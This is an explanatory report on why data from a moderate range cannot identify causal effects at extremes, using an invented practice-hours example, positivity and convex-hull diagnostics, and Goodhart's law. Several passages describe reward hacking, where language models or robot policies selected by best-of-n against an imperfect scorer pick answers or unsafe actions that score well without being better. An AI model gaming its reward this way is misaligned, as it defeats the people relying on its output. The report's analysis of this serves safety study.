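# Why data from a moderate regime cannot identify causal structure at the extremes

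## The problem and the concepts it needs

Extrapolation means predicting an outcome at values of a variable for which nobody has data. People need it whenever something has worked well over a moderate range and they want to take it further, for example by giving a drug at a higher dose than the trials tested or by training an AI system harder against a score that has worked so far. Causes may work differently beyond the moderate range, and data from within it can look the same whether they do or not.

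The rest of this report uses one invented example. A school plans its practice programme by weekly hours of practice, x. In randomized trials, students practise between 0 and 10 hours a week, and each extra hour raises exam scores by about one point. These results look excellent, and someone proposes 20 hours a week.

Here are two ways the world could be. In world A the exam points gained, y, follow

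y = x + noise,

where the noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. In world B students tire once they pass 12 hours. Fatigue is Z = max(0, x − 12), which stays at zero up to 12 hours and then grows by one unit per hour, and

y = x − 4Z + noise.

At 20 hours Z equals 8, so the average gain is 20 points in A and 20 − 32 = −12 points in B. In B the gain peaks at 12 hours, then falls by a net 3 points per hour, reaching zero at 16 hours. But the two equations are identical up to 12 hours, and the trials stopped at 10. A later section proves that adding more students in that range, however many, cannot distinguish A from B.

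### Proxies and pressure

The goal is what someone wants, here exam points. The proxy is the measurable stand-in that they optimize, here hours. A school knows the hours when it draws up a timetable but learns the exam results only months later. Such a delay is the usual reason for using a proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) states more generally that a decision-maker with incomplete knowledge of the goal can act only on the proxy. In the paper's simplest model, the decision-maker sets a threshold and admits only those states of the world whose proxy value reaches it. Optimization pressure is how strongly someone selects or changes options to increase the proxy, and it rises with the threshold.

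Another way to apply pressure is best-of-n, which means drawing n options and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose a computer drafts timetables with practice hours uniformly distributed between 0 and 20, and the school keeps the draft with the most hours out of n. That draft has 20n/(n + 1) hours on average, which is 10 for a single draft and 16 for the best of four. The same change from one draft to four raises the average gain from 10 points to 16 in world A but lowers it from 3.6 points to −1.2 in world B.

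In AI the proxy is often a reward model, a learned scorer that stands in for human judgement when engineers train a system. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how it comes about. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Engineers then fit a score r under which the chance that people prefer the first answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

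P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

An answer that leads another by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred. Further training raises the scores of the language model's answers. If the scorer is imperfect, the model can learn to produce answers that score well without being better, which researchers call reward hacking.

Best-of-n does the same without retraining. The language model produces n answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that the method is widely used in practice and is vulnerable to reward hacking.

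Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested how extra optimization pressure affects simulated robot arms. A fixed policy proposed n short action sequences, a simulator with deliberate errors scored them, and the arm carried out the highest-scoring one. In one group of human-safety tasks, the share of episodes completed safely fell from 82% (41 of 50) at n = 30 to 70% (35 of 50) at n = 75. This drop could be chance, and the researchers singled the group out because the effect was stronger there. Across all 60 task cases, safe completion rose slightly, from 43.8% at n = 1 to 47.0% at n = 75. An accurate scorer would have brought it to 49.8%.

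Their replay of saved decisions is more informative. They took decisions with 75 stored candidate actions each and applied a rule that considers only actions the scorer predicts to be safe. The rule picked an action that was actually unsafe in 95 decisions when it could choose from the first 5 candidates, and in 161 when it could choose from all 75. The scorer already made errors among the first 5, and adding candidates gave the rule more chances to pick an unsafe action that the scorer had predicted to be safe.

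### What an experiment can and cannot reach

Data on practice hours and exam points can come from observation, where students choose how much to practise, or from an experiment, where the experimenter sets the amount. Observational data are open to confounding, where a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a job-training programme in which people with more education or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and also more likely to find work without the programme. Comparing people who enrolled with people who did not therefore mixes the effect of the training with the effects of education and motivation. Assigning places by lottery separates the training's effect from the others.

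The trials in the running example are randomized, so confounding does not explain why we cannot decide between A and B. Even a flawless experiment with data only up to 10 hours could not rule out either one.

This is because an experiment measures a particular contrast. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) treats a causal effect as a comparison of outcomes under different actions, with the example that "the causal effect of aspirin" means nothing until one specifies the actions, such as 150 mg by mouth daily for five years against no aspirin. The school's trials measured the effect of 10 hours against 0. The effect of 20 hours against 0 is a different quantity, which the trials did not measure because no student in them had 20 hours.

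Support is the name for the set of values that the data-gathering process can produce. The economist Charles Manski gives a precise test for a single variable. In Manski (1992), *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, a value is on the support if there is a positive probability of observing something arbitrarily close to it, and off the support if there is zero probability of observing anything within some distance of it. Twenty hours is off the support. So is 10.5, since the trials cannot produce a student within a quarter of an hour of it. (Positivity, which the next section applies, is the corresponding requirement in causal inference.)

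Manski also draws the subject's central distinction, between identification and statistical inference. Identification concerns what one could conclude from a sample of unlimited size, while statistical inference, which includes estimation, concerns the weaker conclusions that a finite sample allows. At 8 hours a week, the school has only an estimation problem. The standard error of the average gain is 0.1 points with 100 students and 0.01 with 10,000. At 20 hours, the school has no students whose gains it could average. As Manski says, larger samples sharpen the inferences one can already make, but new kinds of inference need new knowledge or a new way of collecting data.

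McCormick (2026), in *Position*, turns this into a definition that also covers intermediate cases. A quantity is identified when every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions gives the same answer. It is partially identified when those mechanisms limit the answer to a bounded or otherwise structured set. If A and B were the only candidates, the average gain at 20 hours would be partially identified as either 20 or −12.

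Failures of identification are sometimes harmless. Adding 5 to every score of a reward model leaves every predicted preference unchanged, because the predictions depend only on differences between scores. No number of human comparisons can therefore determine the absolute level of the scores. Best-of-n doesn't need that level because it uses only the ranking. The failure does matter for the school, because it needs the answer at 20 hours.

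### Extremal Goodhart

The question entered AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, through Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy, remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later argued that the law covers at least four mechanisms, and his paper with Manheim grew out of that taxonomy. The four types are regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The adversarial type, in which other agents with their own aims undermine the proxy, plays little part here.

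Extremal Goodhart is the variant that matters for extrapolation. When a proxy takes an extreme value, conditions may differ greatly from the ordinary ones in which people observed its relation to the goal. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the paper, gives the example of height as a proxy for basketball ability. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play. People that tall are so rare that they hardly affect the correlation in the population, so a strong correlation is no evidence that such exceptions don't exist.

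Abram Demski and Garrabrant argue in MIRI's *Robust Delegation* that a proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimization, and that stronger optimization can then lead into a very different domain with little or no warning. An engineer who tests a system only under weak optimization and finds no problems therefore hasn't checked whether the proxy holds under stronger optimization.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms. In the first, model insufficiency, the relation between proxy and goal is the same everywhere, but people have learned too simple a version of it. They may have fitted a straight line because the higher-order terms were small in the range they observed. Suppose the true gain from practice contained a term −0.001x³, where x is hours of practice. This term would lower the gain by 0.125 points at 5 hours and 1 point at 10, which a small trial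 could easily miss, but by 8 points at 20. Enough data between 0 and 10 hours would reveal the term. Anyone with good reason to assume that the same formula holds beyond 10 hours could then correct the forecast.

In the second form, change in regime, the relation itself differs beyond some value of the proxy. With G for the goal, M for the metric, and b and c for two constant offsets, their simple model is

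G = M + b, where M ≤ a,

G = M + c, where M > a.

Someone who has learned b perfectly from data below the boundary a still knows nothing about c. World B has the same structure with the boundary at 12 hours: y = x + noise up to that point, and y = 48 − 3x + noise above it. In the formula with offsets, however, the goal jumps at the boundary and then keeps rising with the metric, so enough further optimization makes up for a downward jump. In world B the slope turns negative above the boundary, so each additional hour lowers the goal further.

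Such a change can come from the instrument or from the process being measured, as two examples about wind show. Above its design tolerance, a wind-speed instrument may give readings that are systematically too low. The relation between measured speed and storm damage then changes at the top of the instrument's range, although the wind itself behaves as before. A sturdier instrument would fix this. The second example is the relation between wind speed and height. In the atmospheric boundary layer, which reaches up to very roughly a kilometre, drag from the ground affects the wind. Above it, that drag no longer matters, and pressure differences and the Earth's rotation largely set the wind's speed. A formula that is correct within the layer fails above it, and better instruments near the ground would not help, because a different process generates the wind higher up.

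Regressional Goodhart is milder than a regime change. High scores are partly luck, so the option selected for its score tends to be worse than the score suggests, but the relation between proxy and goal holds at the upper end as well as it did before. For that reason, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that it should not be named after Goodhart. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a proxy that correlates with the goal but does not cause it, as when a person takes up basketball to grow taller. By contrast, a regime change can occur even when the proxy does cause the goal throughout the tested range.

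The running example is of this last kind. In both worlds, practice does raise exam results up to 10 hours, and the open question is whether it still does beyond that.

### The claim

The claim is that data from the moderate range alone do not determine what happens at the extremes. The word "alone" matters because an added assumption can supply an answer. If we assume that the straight line continues, the answer is 20 points, but it is only as reliable as that assumption.

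The claim does not imply that a regime change is likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same reservation about proxies in general. It says that a proxy needs validation under the selection pressure it will guide, but that this does not mean every proxy turns harmful or stronger optimization always hurts. Uncertainty about whether A or B is true is also not enough by itself to reject the proposal. If A and B were the only possibilities and p the probability of B, 20 hours would bring 20 − 32p points on average, against 10 points for the tested programme. The longer programme would therefore have the higher average gain whenever p is below about 31%. The school would have to estimate p from evidence other than the trials.

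## Checking whether the data reach the question

Before anyone fits a model, the school has to write down exactly what it proposes. "Twenty hours a week" could mean 20 hours for every student, or only for those who already manage 10. A more cautious plan would add two hours to whatever each student does now. These interventions need different data. If current hours are spread evenly from 0 to 10, adding two hours keeps four fifths of the students at 10 hours or less, where the trials measured outcomes, and moves the other fifth above that range. Giving everyone 20 hours moves every student above it.

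### Positivity

Positivity, also called overlap, makes this comparison exact. It requires that every treatment value asked about can occur in the data for every kind of case asked about. For a treatment A that people either take (A = 1) or do not take (A = 0), Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, express it as

Pr(A = a | C = c) ≥ ε > 0, for a = 0 and a = 1,

for every combination of characteristics c that occurs in the population. The small number ε keeps the probability away from zero. To see why the condition matters, suppose C includes everything that confounds the comparison. The average outcome if everyone took the treatment is then

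Σ E[Y | A = 1, C = c] · Pr(C = c), summed over all c.

This weights the average outcome among treated people of each kind by how common that kind is, then adds the results. If people of some kind can never take the treatment, their term in the sum is undefined. Zivich and colleagues give the example of the effect of pregnancy on heart disease among everyone living in the United States, many of whom cannot become pregnant.

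Doses and hours vary continuously, so a probability density f replaces the probability. *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (Bao and Schomaker, 2025) requires f(a | c) > 0 for every dose a in question and practically every c. A dose can lie within the overall range and still fail this condition. Had the school capped beginners at 5 hours, the trials could not answer a question about 8 hours for all students, because no beginner would have practised that much. With a continuous treatment, unlike a yes-or-no one, the analyst also has to use data from nearby values, such as 7.9 and 8.1 hours, because hardly any student practises exactly 8. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues* (Ring and Schomaker, 2025) concludes that one cannot discuss positivity for continuous treatments without also discussing how far one is willing to extrapolate.

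A policy is a rule that assigns treatments, possibly different ones to different people. Adding two hours to each student's current amount is a policy. Write f_d(a | c) for the density of treatments that the policy would produce. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, state the condition as

f_d(a | c) = 0 wherever f(a | c) = 0.

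The data must include each treatment that the policy assigns, among the kind of people who would receive it. This is a weaker requirement than positivity for every dose. In Ring and Schomaker's example, a rule gives women 5 g of a drug and men 3 g. The data must then include women who took 5 g and men who took 3 g, but need not include women who took 3 g or men who took 5 g.

### What more data can do

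A violation of positivity is structural if the value can never occur in the data, and practical if it can occur but does so too rarely to learn from. Zivich and colleagues call these deterministic and stochastic violations. They treat deterministic violations as a failure of identification and stochastic ones as a problem of estimation.

It is often impossible to determine from the data alone which of the two has occurred. Zivich and colleagues construct a table with 15 people of one kind, all of whom took the treatment. Such people may always take it, or each may have a 1% chance of not taking it, in which case all 15 would take it 86% of the time. If the chance is 1%, a sample of about 300 such people has a 95% chance of including at least one who did not take the treatment, and a much larger sample would include enough of them to estimate an average, whereas if the chance is zero, no sample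 will include any. Deciding between these cases requires background knowledge about why people take the treatment.

Even a practical violation can persist in a larger sample. Zivich and colleagues point out that this happens when a characteristic is continuous, such as body mass index, because almost no two people share the same value. Researchers then have to pool similar people to some extent.

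Ring and Schomaker argue that true structural violations are extremely rare. Doctors sometimes prescribe a drug to a patient who should not have it, and patients sometimes ignore instructions, so the probability is tiny but not zero. This seems right for much of medicine. It is less convincing for designed experiments and engineered systems, where a hard limit can be part of the process. The school's cap of 10 hours is such a limit. (A new trial could have a higher cap, which is why one should always call a violation structural relative to a particular way of gathering data.)

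In simulations, Koo and colleagues applied a policy that pushed some people across a hard boundary in the data. A standard method that assumes positivity produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value as little as 60% of the time. The researchers also tried designs with thin tails instead of a hard boundary, and coverage did not improve steadily in any of them as the sample grew from 500 to 5,000.

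### Ordinary values in combinations that never occur

It is easy to see when a value of one variable lies outside the data, but harder with several variables, because each can take an ordinary value while the combination never occurs. Rudolph, Inose and colleagues (2025), in *Everything all at once*, studied pesticide use near the homes of mothers in a farming valley in California. Halving each woman's exposure to neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides, keeps every value within the range observed for neonicotinoids. But women with high exposure to manganese fungicides rarely had low exposure to neonicotinoids, so many of the halved values give combinations that lie outside the data.

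Koo and colleagues name two causes, dimension and correlation. Each added variable gives a combination another way to be new, and correlation confines the data to a narrow band, so even a small step across the band falls outside the data. Suppose two exposures are normally distributed, and a person is one standard deviation above the mean on one and one below on the other. Neither value is unusual on its own, but the combination becomes much rarer as the correlation between the exposures rises. About 29% of people have a combination at least this unusual if the correlation is 0.2, compared with about one in 22,000 if it is 0.9.

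In the California data, five of the seven pesticide classes have a correlation above 0.8 with another class. Koo and colleagues counted how many women would, if their exposures were reduced, fall outside the convex hull of the data, which is the region inside a skin stretched tightly around the data points. If all seven exposures fall together by 20%, at least 97% of the women stay inside. If only neonicotinoids fall, a quarter of the women are outside after a 5% reduction and nearly half after a 20% reduction. The data therefore support the joint reduction, even though it removes more pesticide in total.

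A table of correlations is not enough to check whether the data reach the question. In Rudolph and colleagues' study, the weedkillers glyphosate and paraquat had little correlation with each other or with the other classes, yet reducing both by 20% moved over 16% of the women outside the hull. Most of these women stayed close to it, and only 2.7% of all the women ended up more than 0.05 units outside, on a scale where each exposure runs from 0 to 1. In a simulation with two uncorrelated exposures that depended on each other in a nonlinear way, the same 20% reduction put 23% of the points more than 0.05 units outside.

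### Hull and distance

The political scientists King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, turned the hull into a practical test. With one variable, the hull is the interval from the smallest to the largest observation. With several, a point q lies inside the hull of the observations x₁ to xₙ if one can write it as a weighted average of them,

q = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Mapping the whole hull is hopeless with many variables, since the number of its faces can grow like n^(k/2) for n observations and k variables. King and Zeng's method skips the map and uses linear programming to check whether suitable weights exist, which takes seconds.

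King and Zeng applied this check to the effects of democracy, a standard question in their field. Their data covered 5,814 country-years of full democracy or autocracy, with measures such as trade openness and infant mortality. A hypothetical autocratic Poland in 1990 lies inside the convex hull of the data, because other autocracies resembled Poland. A hypothetical autocratic Canada in 1996 lies outside it. When King and Zeng switched every autocracy to a full democracy and every full democracy to an autocracy, only 28% of the resulting cases fell inside the hull. Much of the literature had been estimating effects from comparisons outside the hull without mentioning this.

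A point inside the hull may still be far from any data. If the school had tried only 0 to 2 hours and 8 to 10 hours, 5 hours would pass the test with no student anywhere near it. A single outlier can also stretch the hull. One student who practised 25 hours would bring the 20-hour question inside. King and Zeng assume that the analyst has removed outliers first, and for the gaps they add a measure of distance. It adapts one by the statistician J. C. Gower:

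G² = (1/K) · Σ |qₖ − xₖ| / rₖ, summed over the K variables,

where rₖ is the range of variable k in the data. A value of 0.3 means that the two points are, on average, 30% of the way across the data from each other. As a rule of thumb, King and Zeng count an observation as near if its distance is below roughly the average distance between all pairs of observations, and they report the share of the data that is near. For a democratic Hungary in 1989 the share was about 25%, and for a democratic Saudi Arabia in 1996 it was practically zero.

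With hours as the only variable, the nearest student to 20 hours has 10, at a distance of 1.0. For 11 hours, the nearest is at a distance of 0.1. Both points fall outside the hull, so the distance separates two cases that the hull test does not. But averaging over variables can hide a large gap in one of them. Suppose the school also records nine other characteristics, and an analyst compares an imagined student at 20 hours with a real one at 10 hours who matches on all nine. The distance is then 1.0 divided by 10, or 0.1, which would have counted as near in the democracy data, where the threshold was about 0.12. An analyst who cares about one variable should look at the distance in that variable separately.

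### The dispute over the hull test

Sambanis and Michaelides (2008), in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*, objected that both tests are too severe. In their simulations, the tests often produced warnings of extrapolation when the data were constructed to carry no such risk. They called this the n/k problem because the warnings become more frequent as the number of observations n falls relative to the number of variables k.

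Simple arithmetic reproduces the effect. If we draw 100 observations of one continuous variable and then one more from the same population, the new one falls outside the observed range with probability 2/101, or about 2%. With ten independent variables, a new observation from the same population falls outside the range of at least one of them with probability 18%. The hull is smaller than the box that these ranges form, so the chance of falling outside the hull is even higher.

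In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2009) replied that this is how the test ought to behave. Dividing each of ten variables into ten groups gives ten billion cells, and a thousand observations leave nearly all of them empty. When they reran the simulations, the average distance from a data point to its closest match in the other treatment group grew as n fell and k rose. They also objected to their critics' definition of extrapolation, which counts only points outside the support of the population. A normal distribution has no outer limit, so under that definition no question about a normally distributed variable would require extrapolation, however extreme the value.

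Sambanis and Michaelides were mainly concerned with structural violations, and they are right that a point outside the hull does not establish one. King and Zeng were mainly concerned with what the sample at hand can support, which matters more to someone who has to act on existing data. Knowing that a far larger sample would have contained similar cases is little help to that person. King and Zeng concede that the population-based definition can be reasonable for a researcher who is sure of the population and the formula for the outcome, and sure that the formula still holds out to the new point. The dispute makes no difference at 20 hours of practice, because that value lies outside both the sample and the population that the trials can produce.

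### Diagnostics for continuous treatments

Neither of King and Zeng's tests treats the treatment differently from other variables. Bao and Schomaker's non-overlap ratio does, and it gives the share of people for whom a given dose is out of reach. The analyst first estimates the density of the treatment among people with each set of characteristics c. For each c, one then finds the highest-density region R(c), the most typical doses that together hold, say, 95% of the probability. The ratio for a dose a is

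τ(a) = Pr(a lies outside R(C)).

Suppose students choose their own hours. Beginners' hours are normally distributed around 3 and advanced students' around 7, both with a standard deviation of 1. The regions run from about 1 to 5 hours for beginners and from about 5 to 9 for advanced students. If 60% of the students are beginners, the non-overlap ratio at 7 hours is 0.6, even though 7 hours is well inside the overall range.

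A fixed density cutoff would be simpler than the region R(c), but it would depend on the units, which R(c) does not. For example, values spread evenly from 0 to 10 hours have a density of 0.1 per hour, or about 0.0017 per minute.

The method grew out of the CHAPAS-3 trial, with HIV-positive children in Zambia and Uganda. Doctors wanted to know how the risk of treatment failure depends on the concentration of the drug efavirenz in the blood, from 0 to 6 mg per litre. Most of the data lay between 1 and 3.5 mg per litre. Children who break the drug down slowly may be unable to reach very low concentrations at any acceptable dose, and those who break it down quickly rarely reach high ones.

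The ratio has its own limitations. It depends on a density estimate, which is unreliable where data are sparse. It doesn't measure how far a dose lies from the data, so 11 hours and 100 hours would both score 1 in the school's trials. It also doesn't account for sample size. With ten million people, half a million would have doses outside their own 95% regions, which may be plenty to learn from. And as Bao and Schomaker note, the ratio is uninformative when the treatment is uniformly distributed, because no dose is more typical than another. If the school's trials assign hours uniformly, the ratio cannot distinguish among values between 0 and 10.

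Ring and Schomaker's alternative does take sample size into account. They count effective data points. An observation at the point in question counts as 1, and observations further away count for less. By their rule of thumb, an observation half a standard deviation away in the treatment counts as one half. With 1,000 students spread evenly over 0 to 10 hours, this gives about 307 effective students at 5 hours, 64 at 11 hours and almost none at 20.

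The 64 effective students offer only limited reassurance, since no student practised 11 hours. As Ring and Schomaker acknowledge, the count depends on an assumption about how close to 11 hours a student's practice time must be to tell us about results at 11. They write that someone 1.81 m tall is a good guide to how someone 1.80 m tall will do in a job interview, but a poor guide to whether that person can walk through a 1.80 m door without bending. If exam results changed abruptly at 10.5 hours, the 64 effective students would be no guide to results at 11 hours.

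### Optimization as a policy

Optimization is also a policy, because it changes how often each option occurs. The school's computer-drafted timetables are spread evenly from 0 to 20 hours, and half of them lie beyond the range of the trials. If the school picks the best of n drafts, the probability that its pick lies beyond that range is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which is 94% for four drafts and 99.9% for ten. Even though the drafting program stays the same, choosing among its drafts is enough to move the school out of the range where anyone has measured exam results.

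In a more favourable case, people have measured the goal on samples from the same process that supplies the options. Engineers might inspect 10,000 answers from a language model, find no serious failure, and then deploy the model with best-of-n. Let p(o) be the probability that a single draw yields option o. Best-of-n can return o only if o is among the n draws, and each draw is o with probability p(o). The probability that best-of-n selects o is therefore

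q(o) ≤ n · p(o).

Best-of-n always satisfies positivity in the formal sense, because an option with probability zero keeps probability zero. The trouble is that it can multiply an option's probability by up to n, which can make a very rare option common.

If a failure has a base probability of one in a million and the highest proxy score, best-of-n selects it whenever it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. A test of n samples includes the failure with the same probability.

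| Samples tested, or options drawn (n) | Chance that the failure appears |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.63 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.95 |

A test of 10,000 samples misses the failure with probability 0.99, while a single run of best-of-1,000,000 selects it with probability 0.63. The engineers would need about 3 million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Looking only at the highest-scoring answers in the test would not help, since the failure is almost certainly not among the 10,000.

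The bound also shows how much pressure a clean test can justify. If N independent samples contain no failures, then with 95% confidence the base rate of failures is below about 3/N. Best-of-n multiplies that rate by at most n, so at most about 3n/N of its selections are failures. With 10,000 clean samples, the engineers can keep this limit at 1% only up to about best-of-33. For best-of-1,000,000, they would need 300 million clean samples. These figures assume the worst case, in which failures score higher than all other answers. If failures score no better than other answers, best-of-n selects them no more often than a single draw does, but the engineers cannot learn how failures score from a sample that contains none.

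All of this assumes that the optimizer chooses among random draws. A program that searches directly for the timetable with the most hours might return 40 hours a week, if the rules allow it. The drafting program never goes above 20, so a 40-hour timetable has a base probability of zero.

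## Why more data from the same range cannot settle the question

The school's trials cannot produce data at 20 hours of practice. A short proof shows that neither ten thousand more students between 0 and 10 hours nor a cleverer analysis would reveal whether practice keeps helping beyond that range.

### Two worlds, one set of data

A trial with n students records each student's weekly hours x and points gained y. Every student has 10 hours or fewer, so fatigue Z is zero for all of them. In world A a student's gain is x + noise, and in world B it is x − 4 × 0 + noise, which is the same. Therefore, for any n, every possible set of results has the same probability in both worlds. This holds even if the researchers choose each student's hours based on earlier results, as long as the hours stay within that range.

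The data have the same distribution in both worlds, so any method that turns them into an answer, whether a regression, a neural network or a panel of experts, returns each answer with the same probability in both. Suppose a method returns "A" with probability p and "B" otherwise. It is then wrong with probability 1 − p in world A and p in world B. These add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. A method that always returns "A", for example, is never wrong in world A but always wrong in world B. Tossing a coin is wrong half the time in each world, and no method has a lower error rate than that in both.

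McCormick states this as a corollary. If two mechanisms produce the same data but imply different answers to a question, every estimator is wrong at least half the time under one of them, whatever the sample size. Plummer (2026), in *Hypothesis Testing over Observable Regimes in Singular Models*, proves the corresponding result for tests. If two hypotheses share a data distribution, the worst-case rates of wrongly rejecting the first and wrongly keeping it add up to at least 1. One simulation drew data from a mixture of two bell curves and tested whether curve 1 or curve 2 had the higher mean. Swapping the curves' labels doesn't change the data, so the two error rates still added up to about 1 as the sample grew.

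The school would rather have a number than a verdict, so let T be any estimate of the average gain at 20 hours. The true value is 20 in A and −12 in B, which are 32 points apart. Wherever T lies, its distances from the two values satisfy

|T − 20| + |T + 12| ≥ 32.

T has the same distribution in both worlds, so the inequality also holds for the expected errors, and at least one of those must be 16 points or more. Three ways of choosing T show how the error moves between the worlds without going away:

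| Method | Answer at 20 hours | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the straight line | 20 | 0 | 32 |
| Hold the last value constant | 10 | 10 | 22 |
| Take the midpoint | 4 | 16 | 16 |

The second method is more common than it looks. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) points out that tree ensembles, a popular family of machine-learning methods, implicitly hold the outcome constant beyond the data. The midpoint, an average gain of 4 points, has the smallest worst-case error but is true in neither world.

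Reporting an interval is more honest, but the interval must be wide. A 95% confidence interval that is valid in both worlds must contain 20 at least 95% of the time and −12 at least 95% of the time. It therefore contains both values at least 90% of the time, and must be at least 32 points long whenever it does. This minimum length is the same whether the trial has ten students or ten million.

The figure of 16 depends on the choice of world B. If each unit of fatigue subtracted k points instead of 4, the two worlds would differ by 8k points at 20 hours and the bound would be 4k, so the worst-case error has no limit unless k does. A break can also be smooth. McCormick takes any curve that fits the data and adds a smooth bump that is zero wherever there are data, so the new curve fits exactly as well. A bump between 19 and 21 hours could raise or lower the gain at 20 by any amount. Excluding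 it requires a limit on how steeply the curve can change, and the trials do not provide one for untested hours.

### More data and different data

The proof applies to more data of the same kind, but different data can decide the matter quickly, as McCormick shows with a simulation of Gregor Mendel's pea experiments. Crossing pure round-yellow peas with pure wrinkled-green ones gives a first generation that is all round and yellow. Crossing those plants with each other gives a ratio of 9 round-yellow to 3 round-green to 3 wrinkled-yellow to 1 wrinkled-green. Mendel explained the ratio by hereditary factors that parents pass on. Under a crude rival explanation, each pea is round with probability 3/4 and yellow with probability 3/4, regardless of its parents. Both explanations predict the same ratio, so the 6,000 simulated offspring of this cross could not separate them, and more offspring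 from the same cross would not help.

Crossing a first-generation plant with a wrinkled-green one would distinguish Mendel's rule from its rival. Mendel's rule predicts equal numbers of all four types, while the rival still predicts 9/16 round-yellow. Among 100 offspring, that is about 25 round-yellow peas under Mendel's rule and about 56 under the rival.

The dispute over the cause of epidemics was similar. Nineteenth-century doctors who blamed bad air could correctly point out that foul surroundings predicted disease and that cleaning them up often improved health. Germ theory implied both too, because the same surroundings harboured microbes. By McCormick's account, more cases of that sort would not necessarily have resolved the question. Evidence that distinguished between the two explanations helped, such as comparisons between households with different water sources.

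For the school, one student at 20 hours would be more useful than any number of students at 10 hours or fewer, because the two worlds differ by 32 points at 20 hours and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

### An arrow that leaves no trace

Researchers often draw a causal structure as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. World B's diagram has arrows from practice to exam results, from practice to fatigue, and from fatigue to exam results. World A's diagram lacks the last one. The trials do not show whether that arrow exists, so the causal structure is uncertain, not just the shape of a curve.

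Suppose the school measured fatigue and fitted the regression

y = βx + γZ + noise.

Z is zero for every student, so γZ is zero whatever γ is. The values γ = −4, γ = 0 and γ = 4 fit the data equally well. More students would narrow down β, but Z would be zero for them too, so γ would stay as uncertain as it was before the trial.

Rabel, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems*, describe the same situation with the weather. Some outcome depends on temperature, but only above freezing. Winter temperatures never rise above freezing, so winter data show no dependence, even though the mechanism is the same as in summer. They therefore distinguish two causal diagrams for winter. The descriptive one includes an arrow only if the effect varies with the cause over the values that occur in winter, so it omits the arrow from temperature. The physical one considers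 all the values that occur at any time of year, so it keeps the arrow. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) makes the same distinction, separating links that something has switched off from links that are invisible because the data lie in a range where the effect does not vary with the cause.

World B fits this description. The causal law does not change at 12 hours, since a unit of fatigue lowers the score by 4 points at any level of practice. The relation between hours and points changes at 12 hours because fatigue starts to vary. Rabel and colleagues suggest that something like this may explain why causal mechanisms that researchers presume to be robust seem to change in extreme events such as droughts.

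In their example, someone with summer data can combine it with the winter data and see the causal arrow, but the school has only the equivalent of winter data.

Randomization removes confounding, but it does not identify effects outside the range of doses assigned. Pfister and Bühlmann consider the general case of a dose-response curve, the average outcome if everyone received a given dose. Even when all the usual causal assumptions hold, the data identify the curve only at doses that can occur. Random assignment between 0 and 10 hours therefore does not identify the effect of 20 hours, because 20 hours has no chance of being assigned, which is a structural violation of positivity.

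### What the data can refute

The trials are not powerless against the idea of a break. Suppose fatigue began at b hours, somewhere below 10, and still cost 4 points per unit. Students with 10 hours would then gain 4(10 − b) points less than the straight line predicts. To decide between the break and the straight line, the school can put n students on 10 hours and see which prediction their average gain is closer to. This goes wrong in either case with probability

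Φ(−2(10 − b)√n),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To bring the error down to about 2.3%, the school needs n = 1/(10 − b)² students.

| Fatigue begins at | Students needed at 10 hours |
|---|---|
| 9 hours | 1 |
| 9.9 hours | 100 |
| 9.99 hours | 10,000 |
| 10 hours or later | no number is enough |

For any fixed break inside the range, the error falls quickly as the trial grows. If fatigue starts at 9.9 hours, the error is about 0.003% with 400 students. Plummer gives the general rule that if two hypotheses imply data distributions that are always at least some fixed distance apart, there are tests whose errors shrink exponentially with the sample size. If the distance can be arbitrarily small, what one can detect depends on both the distance and the sample size, as the table shows.

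So the school can discover a break below 10 hours and, with enough students, rule out any sizeable one there, but it cannot confirm that there is no break above 10. Trials in this range could therefore refute the claim "one point per hour, however many hours", but they could never establish it.

*One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) describes a related asymmetry, in which data can put a lower limit on some quantities but generally not an upper limit. One such quantity is the number of peaks in a distribution, such as that of exam scores. Donoho's method considers every distribution close enough to the sample to be plausible at 95% confidence, and finds the smallest number of peaks among them. If that number is three, one can say with 95% confidence that the true distribution has at least three peaks. The data cannot rule out more, because moving one millionth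 of the probability into a narrow spike adds a peak while hardly changing the distribution, so every plausible distribution has equally plausible neighbours with more peaks. Donoho lists the number of terms in a model as another such quantity, so data may show that a formula needs at least three terms, but not that three are enough.

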